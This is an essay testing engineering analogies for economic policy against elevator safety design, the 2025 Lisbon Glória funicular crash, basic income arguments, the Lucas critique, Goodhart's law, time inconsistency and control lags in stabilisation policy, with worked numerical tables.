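# Why Economies Cannot Be Engineered Like Elevators: The Limits of Engineering Analogies in Economic Policy

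## How an elevator fails safely, and the case for building an economy the same way

An engineering analogy in economic policy compares an economy to something people build, such as an engine, a thermostat or an elevator, to argue for or against a policy. Such comparisons are common in everyday speech, as when people say that governments prime pumps, pull levers or worry about overheating. Engineers can design a machine so that a broken part hurts nobody, and some writers conclude that a government could arrange taxes, payments and market rules so that a lost job or a failed bank ruins nobody. Others answer that, unlike an elevator, an economy consists of people, who notice the safety device and change their behavior because of it.

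The elevator is a good test case because its protection is simple enough to explain completely and very rarely fails. It uses fail-safe design, which means that a fault puts the system into a condition that harms no one, called the safe state. For an elevator, the safe state is a car stopped in its shaft.

### What stops the car

In most tall buildings the car hangs from several steel ropes, which run up over a grooved wheel at the top of the shaft and down to a counterweight on the other side. A motor turns the wheel, and friction in the grooves moves the ropes. The car has more ropes than it needs, and safety codes also require a large margin of strength, commonly around ten times the load. If six ropes together can hold twelve times the weight of a full car, one rope alone can hold twice that weight.

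The counterweight usually weighs as much as the empty car plus about half the maximum load. If the car weighs 1,000 kilograms and can carry 800, the counterweight weighs 1,400. A full car is then 400 kilograms heavier than the counterweight, and an empty one is 400 kilograms lighter. As long as the ropes connect the two, the motor and brake never have to handle a difference of more than 400 kilograms, even though the car and its load can weigh 1,800. If the brake fails on a nearly empty car, the car rises because the counterweight is heavier.

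An elevator's brake has strong springs that press pads against a drum on the drive wheel, and an electromagnet that pulls the pads away while current flows. When the current stops, for whatever reason, the springs close the brake without anyone having to detect the fault or decide what to do.

That brake grips the wheel, though, so it is useless if every rope breaks. A speed governor covers that case. A separate thin rope moves with the car and spins a small wheel at the top of the shaft. If the car goes too fast, weights on the small wheel swing outwards and jam it, which stops the thin rope. The car keeps moving, so the stopped rope pulls a lever that drives steel wedges between the car and its guide rails. The car's own motion tightens the wedges. This last protection needs neither electricity nor the main ropes.

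All of it relies on five facts about elevators, which are easy to overlook because in a shaft they nearly always hold:

1. A safe state exists. A car stuck between floors is a nuisance, but the people in it are unharmed, so the designer always has somewhere to send the system when anything goes wrong.
2. The load does not react to the brake. Passengers weigh the same whether or not the car has wedges, and they do not load it more heavily because they trust the wedges.
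3. The brake acts at once and with known force. Delay, the time between a disturbance and the effect of the action taken against it, is short, and the designer can calculate in advance how hard the brake will grip.
4. A fault stays in one shaft. A snapped rope puts no extra weight on the ropes next door.
5. Engineers can test the brake. They can load a car, trip the governor on purpose, measure how far the car slides, and do the same again next year. Elisha Otis sold his safety hoist in 1854 by standing on the platform in New York while an assistant cut the rope.

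### What went wrong on the Glória funicular

Engineers cannot take these conditions for granted. On 3 September 2025 a car of the Glória funicular in Lisbon ran away down its hill and killed sixteen people. The Glória is a street railway on a slope, but the Portuguese call it an elevator, and its safety system followed the same principle as an elevator's. The *Nota Informativa* (2025) from GPIAAF, Portugal's air and rail accident investigation office, described the system three days after the accident. Two cars of about 14 tonnes each share one cable, which runs beneath the street and around a large wheel at the top of a 276-metre track, so that each car serves as the other's counterweight. If the cable lost its tension, a mechanism on each car would apply the air brakes at full force. A second device, at the top wheel, would cut the electricity, which would also apply the brakes. On paper,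 the design looks fail-safe.

The cars had travelled about six metres when the cable came away from its fixing inside the upper car. The lower car rolled back about ten metres and stopped. The device at the top wheel cut the power as intended. The driver of the upper car quickly applied both the air brake and the hand brake, but the car kept accelerating, left the rails at a bend after about 170 metres and struck buildings.

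The brakes could stop a moving car only if the other car balanced it, so GPIAAF concluded that they were no backup for the cable. The upper car had 27 people in it and the lower one 33. Assuming 75 kilograms a person, the two differed by about 450 kilograms, which on an 18 per cent slope produces a net pull of around 80 kilograms. Without the cable, the upper car, at some 16 tonnes, pulled downhill with a force of nearly three tonnes. Majumdar (2025), in *Lisbon funicular crash cable was substandard*, wrote that the power cut had disabled the air brake, whereas according to the investigators' September note, a power cut applies it. On either account, the car had no brake able to hold it alone.

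The cable had a rated breaking load of about 68 tonnes, more than twenty times that three-tonne pull. It broke after 337 days of a planned 600, at a point nobody could see without dismantling the fixing. The investigators' preliminary report followed in October. According to O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória reprovado no relatório preliminar do acidente* (2025), they found that the strands had broken gradually, that the cable was not certified for carrying passengers, and that it was unsuitable for the swivels at the Glória's cable ends. But identical cables had run for 601 days on the Glória and 606 on its twin, the Lavra, without incident, and the investigators declined to say what part, if any, the wrong cable had played. They were certain that other factors had contributed.

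Many people had a chance to catch the mistake in the cable purchase. According to ECO News' *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report* (2025), the operator, Carris, asked suppliers in 2022 for cables for three of its lifts but sent them all the specification for one, changing only the diameter. Neither the people who signed the contract nor the warehouse noticed the discrepancy. The workers who fitted the first cable of the batch did notice that it was softer than usual and had a fibre core, and it stretched so much under load that they had to cut off four and a half metres. Someone asked the engineers about it informally, and they took it for a variant that their own specification allowed. Investigators also had evidence, according to Lusa's *Lisbon funicular crash due to technical not political causes* (2025), that staff had not carried out the inspections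 scheduled for the day of the crash at the times on the record sheet. No outside authority supervised the line.

RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that all four of the operator's historic lifts had cables that were not certified for carrying passengers, according to external auditors, who also found no evidence of a magnetic test on the Glória's cable after it was installed in 2024. Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026) reports that the investigators' final report has been delayed from September 2026 to the end of March 2027, so the cause of the break is still open.

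The Glória met two of the five conditions: it had a safe state, and its passengers did nothing to defeat the brakes. It lacked a brake of known and sufficient force and a way to inspect the part that mattered, and the fault spread beyond one car because the shared cable sent both rolling. The crash is good evidence that a device can be fail-safe in its drawings but not in operation, and that someone has to keep paying to make the real device as safe as its design. It is poor evidence that safety engineering fails, because people could have fixed all three problems.

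A year later, engineers were still assessing three of Lisbon's other historic lifts, which had stood idle the whole time, according to Lusa's *Safety inspections on Lisbon's historic funiculars ongoing* (2026). Lisbon could keep them closed that long because people can walk up a hill. No government can stop wages and food sales for a year while it inspects the economy for faults.

### Santens's engineering argument for basic income

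The fullest case for applying this kind of design to economic policy comes from Scott Santens, an American who campaigns for a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He studied engineering for two years before switching to psychology. His *An Engineering Argument for Basic Income* starts from Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. A designer who accepts this law plans for failure by building in fault tolerance, which means that when a component breaks, the system keeps working, perhaps at reduced capacity, and recovers quickly. His examples include the elevator brake and an aircraft that survives the loss of a part.

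He then applies the idea to incomes. Most people get their money from a job, and jobs fail constantly. The backup is public assistance, which in his view fails about as often. Santens counts 13 million Americans who lived in poverty without any federal assistance before the pandemic. By his figures, unemployment insurance reaches about one unemployed person in four, housing assistance one in four of those who qualify, and disability assistance one disabled person in five, after an average wait of two years. Food stamps reach the largest share, three in four poor people, though he says the help lasts three months in every three years. He presents that limit as general, but it applies only to some working-age adults without dependants. He argues that nobody would build a space station where the crew had to work before they received oxygen.

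Santens argues that a basic income would repair the design in several ways. It would add redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when a part fails. A worker with a wage and a basic income has two sources of money, like an aircraft with two engines, and can lose one and still have the other. A basic income would also make failure graceful, meaning that a breakdown stops short of catastrophe. Someone who lost a job would drop to the level of the payment, which Santens would set above the poverty line, rather than to zero. He expects such people to find work again more easily and to take more risks.

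His last point is about control and relies on a few engineering terms. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. When a room gets cold, a thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the room until the thermostat turns it off. This is negative feedback, which shrinks a disturbance. Positive feedback enlarges one, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other depositors into withdrawing their money. Engineers call the thermostat's method bang-bang control, because the heater is either fully on or fully off. Under proportional control, the size of the correction is proportional to the system's distance from its target.

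Santens describes present assistance as bang-bang, meaning that it switches on if the applicant meets the conditions and later switches off. A basic income paid for by taxes would be proportional. In his example, everyone receives $1,000 a month. Someone earning over six figures might pay $1,000 a month in tax towards it and come out even. If their hours were cut, the tax might fall to $500, leaving them a gain of $500. With no income, they would pay no tax and keep the full $1,000. Support would grow for everyone whose income fell, without an application. Economists call such a budget countercyclical because it puts more money into people's hands in bad times and takes more out in good ones.

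The argument is strongest where it stays closest to how the brake works. Each condition attached to assistance is another part that can fail when someone needs help, and a payment that is already running when the job disappears has no such part. The elevator's springs work for the same reason, because their protection is the default and doesn't have to be triggered.

The control part is weaker than it sounds, at least with these numbers. If the tax were a flat share of income and a person broke even at $100,000 a year, the share would be 12 per cent, and someone whose pay fell would get back only 12 cents of every dollar lost. That response is smooth but small. Unemployment insurance often replaces closer to half of a modest wage, though only for the minority who get it. Control theory studies mathematically how strong a correction should be and what happens when it comes late.

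The argument also shifts between the elevator and the aircraft, which are protected on opposite principles. An elevator becomes safe by stopping, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going, so it needs spare engines. An economy is like the aircraft. The floor Santens describes is a safe state for a household, but only while the money still covers food and rent and enough other people keep paying tax. Everybody else's income backs up one person's lost income, much as the weight of each Glória car held the other. If a great many people lose their jobs together, payments net of tax rise just as the tax base shrinks. A government can borrow to cover the gap, and countercyclical policy consists largely of doing so, but how much it can borrow depends on lenders and prices, which a diagram of a single household leaves out.

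Santens concludes that any argument to the contrary is "not sound from an engineering perspective." That goes too far, because an engineer would want to know whether people work less, whether landlords raise rents, and whether the payment has the same effect across a whole country as it does for one family. Field trials have answered some of these questions.

### Too complex to engineer?

Opponents reject the comparison itself. In *The Economy*, an essay published by Econlib, Borders argues that an economy is an ecosystem, which nobody can fix any more than they could fix a rainforest or a coral reef. A clever person can know how the parts of a machine relate to each other. But Borders follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that the knowledge that runs an economy is scattered among billions of people, making the economy "too complex to be engineered." Such an economy is a complex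 system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour nobody can work out by studying the parts one at a time.

Borders's favourite example is the Phillips machine, which went on show at the London School of Economics in 1949. Pumps pushed coloured water through tanks and pipes to imitate the flow of income into spending, taxes, investment and exports, and the machine included a windscreen-wiper motor from a Lancaster bomber. It was a model, a simplified representation that people use to work out how the real thing would behave. It is easier to ridicule than most economic models, mainly because they consist of equations.

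Much of the essay is about language. Borders contrasts phrases in which the economist Paul Krugman talks of buttons to push with Krugman's 1997 statement that no economist he knew thought of the economy as anything like a machine or believed that this made precise predictions possible. The contrast is amusing, but a person can talk loosely about buttons and still have a decent estimate of what a tax cut does. Borders also relies on an analogy, the ecosystem, and concludes from it that the best anyone can do is leave the economy alone. That doesn't follow, because people manage forests and fisheries, some of them well.

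Without the metaphors, the claim becomes a more serious one, that societies are too complex for large designed changes to have predictable effects. Sceptics who hold this view often grant that governments have long known how to do some basic things, such as building roads or moving money from rich to poor. But they doubt that modern economics has added much reliable knowledge, or that officials with interests of their own would use it well.

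Defenders of economic engineering reply that this is an argument from ignorance, because our inability to predict the effects does not show that nobody could. They point out that modern societies are already full of large designed changes, so avoiding design altogether was never an option. They compare the problem to early blood transfusions, which saved some patients and killed others before anyone knew about blood groups, and say the sensible response was to find out why the results differed.

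The reply refutes the blanket claim, but its second half proves less than it seems to. The people who designed the factory or the joint-stock company did not necessarily foresee what it would do. Predictability also comes in degrees. A finance ministry can estimate fairly closely how a rise in the state pension will affect pensioners' incomes, even though nobody can predict who will lose a job next year.

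The sceptic also has a stronger argument, based on what we know about how economic safety devices fail. People respond to them in advance, corrections arrive late, and trouble spreads from one firm or bank to the next. Each of these problems violates a condition that holds in an elevator shaft, and each may affect some policies but not others. The following sections test the five conditions against one kind of evidence at a time, from theory and laboratory experiments to field trials and the record of governments and markets. They begin with the condition that has given economists the most trouble, which is that the load does not react to the brake.

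## Theory: people change their behaviour when they expect the policy

Elevator passengers rarely know how the wedges under the car work, and knowing would not change how far the car slides. People covered by an economic policy usually know about it, often have money at stake, and can act before it takes effect. In the 1970s several economists worked out the consequences. Their argument is more damaging than the complaint that economies are too complex to engineer, because it holds even if two equations describe the whole economy and the government understands it perfectly.

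People's expectations about future prices, incomes and policies affect what they do now, so a policy can have effects before it starts.

### Estimates that expire when the policy changes

By the early 1970s economists were advising governments with large statistical models. They took past data on incomes, spending, prices and taxes, estimated how each had moved with the others, and then changed a tax rate in the model to see what else moved. In outline:

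next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ is a list of estimated numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. The exercise is useful only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that θ, the set of estimated numbers in an economic model, does not stay fixed when policy changes. Those numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. Lucas therefore made θ depend on the policy rule, a stated pattern of response that people can foresee, as opposed to a fresh decision each time. When the rule changes, people decide differently, and estimates made under the old rule go out of date. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

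Lucas's simplest example is household spending. Suppose people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Their pay has always fluctuated, so when it rises they treat part of the rise as temporary and save it. An economist who studies them correctly finds that they spend, say, 30 cents of an extra dollar in the first year. Then the government announces a permanent monthly payment. People expect it to last, so they spend far more of it at once than the old estimate implies. If the payment is constant, the error fades over the years, but Lucas showed that it never fades if the payment grows every year. Anyone estimating the effects of Santens's basic income faces the same difficulty, since people may treat a payment they expect for life differently from one they expect for two years.

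An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of a new machine. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions switches it on and off, and firms know that. While the credit is on, they have an extra reason to buy, because machines will cost more once it ends. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching it on raised the amount of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, and by about seven times as much if firms expected the credit to vanish after a year and return soon afterwards. He assumed that firms could adjust fully within a year, and conceded that a more realistic delay would probably shrink these figures somewhat.

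In this case, firms' reaction strengthens the credit's effect, as if an elevator's load made its brake grip harder. Such a reaction can help a policy designer who has allowed for it. But while the credit is off, firms that expect it to return have a reason to postpone purchases, which could deepen the slump the credit is supposed to relieve.

Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when wages and prices rise faster. It is named after Bill Phillips, who also built the water machine that Borders discusses. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own goods rise before learning whether all prices are rising. They produce more because some of the rise might reflect higher demand for their goods in particular. Output therefore goes up if inflation jumps unexpectedly from 2 to 4 per cent, but not if inflation is 4 per cent every year, because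 sellers allow for it. An economist with data from the steady 2 per cent years would still find a neat trade-off between inflation and output, and governments of the 1960s and 1970s tried to exploit one.

Lucas thought the big models forecast the next few quarters well, partly because their users kept adjusting them to correct for recent errors. But accurate forecasts under an unchanged policy are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new one.

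### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed a similar problem with monetary targets. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Some measures of money count little more than cash and current accounts, while others add savings deposits, and each country chose the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns were in the measures that central banks had picked as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

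Goodhart's law is broader than the Lucas critique because it covers officials as well as the public. An authority that has announced a target wants to be seen to hit it, and may change its own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms it regulates. The law's basis is also weaker, since Goodhart was generalising from limited observation. Central banks should have expected some disappointment even if nobody had reacted, because when they chose the steadiest of several past relations, part of that steadiness was luck and would not last. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the law as a common name for several distinct failures.

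### Levees and games against nature

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the most direct attack on economic engineering in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They say in a footnote that they originally wanted to show that optimal control would work when people have rational expectations. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer rockets and run chemical plants. Rational expectations are forecasts that make the best use of the available information, so they are right on average. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change their minds, and they reached what they called "radical conclusions."

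In optimal control, the controller chooses the best action at each moment, given the system's current state and assuming that later decisions will be made the same way. This works for a rocket because its position depends on past thrust, not future thrust. Kydland and Prescott call such a problem a "game against nature." An economic planner, however, deals with people who try to predict what the planner will do next.

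Kydland and Prescott's plainest example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses there, but that once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would not live there if they knew the government would never build levees. But they expect the government to protect any houses that are built, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees. The engineers make no mistake, and the levees may hold perfectly, but society is worse off than if nobody had built there.

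Two years are enough to show the problem. People make choices this year partly on the basis of what they think the government will do next year. By next year those choices have already been made, so a government looking for the best available action ignores how the expectation of that action influenced them. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer the one the government wants to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott show that a government can safely take each decision as it comes only if people's earlier choices do not depend on the later policy, or if those choices do not affect society's welfare. Compensation after an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prepared for meets this requirement, but protection for houses on a flood plain does not.

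The pair point out that nobody runs patents by optimal control. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent. Taxes on factories raise the same difficulty. *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice* (Kehoe and Chari, 2007) explains that a government short of money will always be tempted to tax existing factories heavily, because their owners cannot unbuild them. Investors who expect such taxes build fewer factories.

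Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that repeatedly tries to optimise an investment tax credit it had previously left alone. Economists estimated how firms invested, and the government calculated the best way to vary the credit, assuming that firms would go on behaving as before. Firms adapted, the economists concluded that the economy's structure had changed, and the government calculated again. The process usually settled down, but whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that worked better. In one run the first two rounds helped and the later ones did harm, leaving the economy clearly worse off than if the government had never touched the credit. In another run the swings grew with every round. Because they chose some of the settings freely, the simulations prove that control can destabilise an economy of this kind but don't show how often it would.

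### The inflation example in numbers

Their best-known example concerns a policymaker who chooses the inflation rate. Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows

u = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

so that it stays at 5 when inflation is what people expected and falls by half a point for every point of surprise. The policymaker dislikes inflation and would like unemployment of 3 per cent, and measures the damage as

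loss = inflation² + 4 × (u − 3)²

If people expect no inflation and the policymaker delivers none, unemployment is 5 per cent and the loss is 4 × 2² = 16. But if expectations stay at zero, the policymaker can reduce the loss by raising inflation. The loss is then inflation² + (4 − inflation)², which is smallest at 2 per cent inflation. Unemployment falls to 4 per cent, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

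People notice, and if they now expect 2 per cent inflation, the policymaker's best choice is 3 per cent, because only inflation above 2 would surprise them. In general, the best choice is 2 plus half of the inflation people expect, so expected and actual inflation both rise until they reach 4 per cent.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the policymaker picks | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
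| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 0, with a kept promise | 0 | 5 | 16 |

At 4 per cent inflation the policymaker has no reason to go higher, because the extra jobs would no longer be worth the extra inflation. Unemployment is back at 5 per cent, the same as with no inflation, but the loss is twice as large. People who can foresee the policy will expect 4 per cent inflation from the start, without going through the intermediate steps. If the policymaker suddenly delivered zero inflation when people expected 4 per cent, unemployment would rise to 7 per cent and the loss to 64.

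The policymaker is well informed and wants only the public good. The problem comes entirely from wanting 3 per cent unemployment in an economy that settles at 5. If the policymaker accepted 5 per cent, zero inflation would be the best choice at every step, and there would be no reason to break the promise. A central banker could therefore accept the algebra and reply that policymakers should stop aiming for a rate the economy cannot sustain. That would solve the problem in the inflation example but not in the flood plain example, where the wish to protect people's houses is reasonable.

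### Making the promise hold

Kydland and Prescott still wanted governments to make policy, but by comparing whole rules, choosing one that works well, and sticking to it. The rules should be difficult to change, and simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Lucas had reached much the same view through his work on forecasting. If a government announces and explains a change of rule, there is some hope of predicting how people will respond, so he thought policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence." Choosing a rule and committing to it is still a form of design, similar to fitting an elevator with a brake whose springs nobody at the controls can overrule.

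Economies have no equivalent of an elevator's safety springs, and Kehoe and Chari warn that a law ordering the central bank to follow a rule is weaker than it looks. Once people have signed wage contracts expecting zero inflation, most of society would gain from a little surprise inflation, and the legislature can permit it. So a rule needs something to deter policymakers from breaking it.

Reputation may be enough to make a policymaker keep a promise. Suppose people believe the promise until it is broken, and expect 4 per cent inflation from then on. In the numbers above, breaking it cuts this year's loss from 16 to 8, but adds 16 to the loss in every later year. Keeping the promise is better as long as the policymaker gives each year at least a third of the weight of the year before, which seems easy to satisfy, except perhaps just before an election. But Kehoe and Chari point out that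 many other patterns of belief are possible, and that it is not obvious how a society would settle on a good one.

A government can also hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and make that person hard to dismiss. If the central banker's loss formula had a 1 in place of the 4, inflation would settle at 1 per cent. Unemployment would still be 5 per cent, and the loss by the public's formula would be 17, almost as low as with a perfect promise. Many countries have made their central banks independent for reasons like this. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that inflation becomes less variable after they do so, with a delay of about five years. Part of that change may reflect the kind of country that chooses independence, since voters who are tired of inflation are likely to want both an independent central bank and steadier inflation.

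Another remedy is to delay new policies. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might pass monetary and tax rules that took effect only two years later. If a higher tax on factories starts in two years, investors have time to hold back, and lawmakers have to reckon with the damage. But dealing with people's reactions in this way makes policy slower to respond, which would be a defect in an elevator brake, since a brake is supposed to act at once. Supporters of rules accept that there must be escape clauses for emergencies, and these bring back the original temptation in a smaller form.

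Buiter (1980), in *The Role of Economic Policy After the New Classical Macroeconomics*, agreed that making the best decision each period gives a poor result, but disagreed that policy should therefore follow a path fixed in advance. He showed that when the future is uncertain, some rule that responds to news always does better than the best fixed path. For example, a government could announce today how much it will raise spending for each unexpected point of unemployment. People would then know how the government will respond, but not whether it will need to. The two sides were closer on this point than they sounded. Kydland and Prescott preferred constant tax rates and steady money growth only until economists had a tested theory of recessions, and the rules that did best in their own simulations responded to events.

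### How much do people react in practice?

In theory, people's reactions can spoil an estimate, but the size of the error depends on how closely they watch policy. Buiter complained that economists who assume rational expectations ignore how people gather and interpret information, and start from the point where everyone has finished learning. Kydland and Prescott knew of a study by Albert Hirsch and Michael Lovell that found systematic errors in firms' forecasts. They replied that the survey data might be biased, and that firms would in any case now correct their errors because the finding had been published. The second reply assumes that company managers read econometric research. Their better argument was that optimal control fails even if people foresee only part of a policy.

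Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, measured the effect in an artificial economy, based on American data, in which people look ahead. He ran it for 120 quarters under an interest-rate policy like the one the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, followed in the 1960s and 1970s, and for another 120 under a different, later policy. He then fitted a model that ignored expectations and checked whether a standard statistical test detected a shift in its estimates at the halfway point. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and policy. The test was set to report a shift 5 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. In the economies where people looked ahead and their behaviour had changed, it typically reported a shift in 6 per cent of runs, and never in more than 16 per cent. The estimates themselves moved only a little,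 even though the economy was built so that the Lucas critique held.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the usual test for shifts in an economic equation can miss real ones. It assumes that the economy's random ups and downs are equally large before and after a shift, but a weak policy against inflation can itself make an economy more erratic. When they corrected for this, the test caught a real shift in the inflation equation 45 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. On American data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no break in the equations for inflation and output. The corrected test found a break in inflation in 1981 and in output in 1983, soon after a break in the Federal Reserve's behaviour in 1980. The timing fits the critique, although other things also changed in those years.

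Much of the disagreement depends on how weak policy was in the 1970s. Rudebusch's method could not handle a policy so weak that inflation might rise without limit, so he strengthened the early policy by about 30 per cent in two of his three comparisons. When Lubik and Surico also considered only policies strong enough to control inflation, their corrected test detected the shift in inflation only 23 per cent of the time. Moderate policy changes therefore seem to make old estimates only moderately less reliable. Even with the 45 per cent detection rate, economists with some 36 years of data would miss a large shift more often than not, which is not very reassuring for anyone who hopes to test economic policy as engineers test brakes.

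Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, cites work by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer in which some models that include expectations were less stable across changes of policy than older ones that extrapolated from the past. But he also cites research by Jonathon Hazell and colleagues, who compared American states. Their evidence suggests that changed beliefs about long-run policy caused most of the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s, the largest American disinflation since the war, though unemployment still passed 10 per cent during it.

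Good policy can also hide its own effects. A perfect thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature however much fuel the heater burns, so someone who saw only the records might conclude that the heater has no effect. Vansteenberghe explains that Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro made the same point about central banks. The better a bank offsets swings in demand, the less those swings show up in inflation, and the link between unemployment and inflation seems to fade from the data. A government that concluded it could now safely let the economy boom would be making the mistake Lucas described.

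Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed that economists can still judge a new rule from past surprises in interest rates alone if people care only about the rates they expect, not the reasons for them. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) treats this condition as a limit on where such predictions apply, not as an escape from the Lucas critique.

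*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper, Tao Zha and Christopher Sims that the public would take a long time to notice a modest change of policy, so the old estimates would hold in the meantime. Lucas had already called that hope false and misleading, because some changes, such as an openly temporary income tax, alter people's spending at once. The argument is reasonable for a central bank that moves interest rates by a quarter of a point, but not for a plan to pay every adult $1,000 a month, which everyone would notice.

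## Theory: corrections that arrive late or with unknown strength

Even if nobody paid attention to economic policy, so that the problem of expectations never arose, correcting an economy would be harder than stopping an elevator. An elevator's brake grips at once and with a known force, whereas a government acts on figures that are weeks or months old and knows only roughly how much effect its action will have.

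Stabilisation policy is government action meant to reduce swings in output, employment or prices. In 1953 Milton Friedman, its best-known critic, split the delay in such policy into three parts, quoted in Okun's *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972): the time before anyone recognises the need for action, the time before the government acts, and the time before the action has an effect. A legislature may take a year to pass a tax cut that then reaches pay packets within weeks. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon, but firms take many months to alter their building plans. A textbook chapter, *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, compares policymakers to a ship's pilot, with the added difficulty that they cannot easily predict how long the delays will be.

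### What Phillips found

Bill Phillips, who built the water machine that Borders ridicules, understood this problem better than most economists of his time. According to Laidler, in *Phillips in Retrospect*, he qualified as an electrical engineer just before the Second World War and later took a sociology degree at the London School of Economics (LSE). He saw the economics he had to study there as a control problem. He and a fellow student, Walter Newlyn, built the machine, later called the MONIAC. Scobie (2020), in *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?*, stresses that they meant it for teaching. Phillips wanted to help non-mathematicians see how the parts of an economy move together, not to guide ministers.

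Water takes time to flow, so the machine showed the path an economy takes as well as where it ends up. Most economists calculated only where output would settle before and after a policy. Phillips objected in *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy* (1954) that a policy with a satisfactory end point could still cause fluctuations along the way, or make a stable economy unstable.

In Phillips's model, production follows demand after a lag, and the government adds or subtracts spending to bring production back to its target. *Control Theory and Economic Policy Optimization* (Derakhshan, 2015) recounts that he took his candidate policies from engineering. One of them, proportional control, sets the extra spending in proportion to the shortfall in output. Even without delay, it cannot fully offset a lasting fall in demand. Suppose private demand falls by 10 for good, and the government spends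 an extra 1 for every 1 that output falls short. Ignoring knock-on effects, output settles 5 below target. It cannot get closer, because if the shortfall vanished, the extra spending would stop and the shortfall would return. Brian Hayes's *Everything Is Under Control* (American Scientist, 2009) describes the same fault in a simple cruise control, which never quite brings the car up to the chosen speed.

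Integral control removes the leftover gap by responding to the running total of past shortfalls, so the government keeps adding spending until output is back on target. Spending already on its way may then push output past the target. Derivative control responds to how fast the gap is changing, which damps the swings.

A government that still faces a gap in output would naturally respond more strongly, or keep adding spending until the gap closed, but either response can make output swing. William Baumol's *Phillips and stabilisation policy as a threat to stability* (2000) credits Phillips with showing that automatic stabilisation can increase instability, and that the adjustments common sense suggests may increase it further. Baumol had published the same conclusions independently in 1960, six years after Phillips.

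The 1954 models used simple lags because Phillips could not easily solve the equations for more realistic ones. He later borrowed electronic simulators from the National Physical Laboratory and the aircraft maker Short Brothers and Harland. In *Stabilisation policy and the time-forms of lagged responses*, Phillips (1957) reported that stabilisation was harder with more realistic lags than his first models suggested.

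### One period late

A simple example shows why delay does so much damage. Suppose output is 10 away from its target and would stay there if left alone. Each period, the government orders a permanent correction of 1.2 times the current gap. The table compares the results when this correction takes effect at once, when it takes effect one period late, and when a late correction is only a quarter of the gap.

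| Period | 1.2 times the gap, at once | 1.2 times the gap, one period late | A quarter of the gap, one period late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |

Both late columns still stand at 10 in period 1, because no correction has arrived by then.

When the correction takes effect immediately, the government overshoots slightly and has almost closed the gap by period 3. When it takes effect a period late, the government orders a correction of 12 in period 0, still sees a gap of 10 in period 1, and orders another 12. As the two corrections take effect, the gap goes from 10 to −2 and then to −14. After that, each wave is about 70 per cent larger than the one before. Hayes's everyday example is a shower whose hot water takes a few seconds to arrive, so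 an impatient bather is alternately scalded and frozen.

The largest safe correction shrinks quickly as the delay grows. In this example, a correction that takes effect at once eventually closes the gap if it is less than twice the gap's size. With a delay of one period, the correction must be smaller than the gap, and with two periods, smaller than about 0.62 of it. The government could instead wait to see what the first correction of 12 did before ordering more, and the gap would then be 10, 10, −2, −2, 0.4. But that works only if the government knows how long the delay is.

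The safety of a correction depends on how strong it is and how soon it comes. Santens prefers proportional support to assistance that switches on and off, but every correction in the table is proportional to the gap, and one column still explodes. A crude on-off policy that always pushed by 4, one period late, would end up swinging between 6 and −6 forever, without settling or getting worse.

His basic income would probably do well on both counts. It would give back 12 cents for each lost dollar, which is too little to cause swings, and a tax deducted from pay falls as soon as the pay does. But if the tax office bills people on last year's income, someone who loses a job in March may wait until the following year for the relief.

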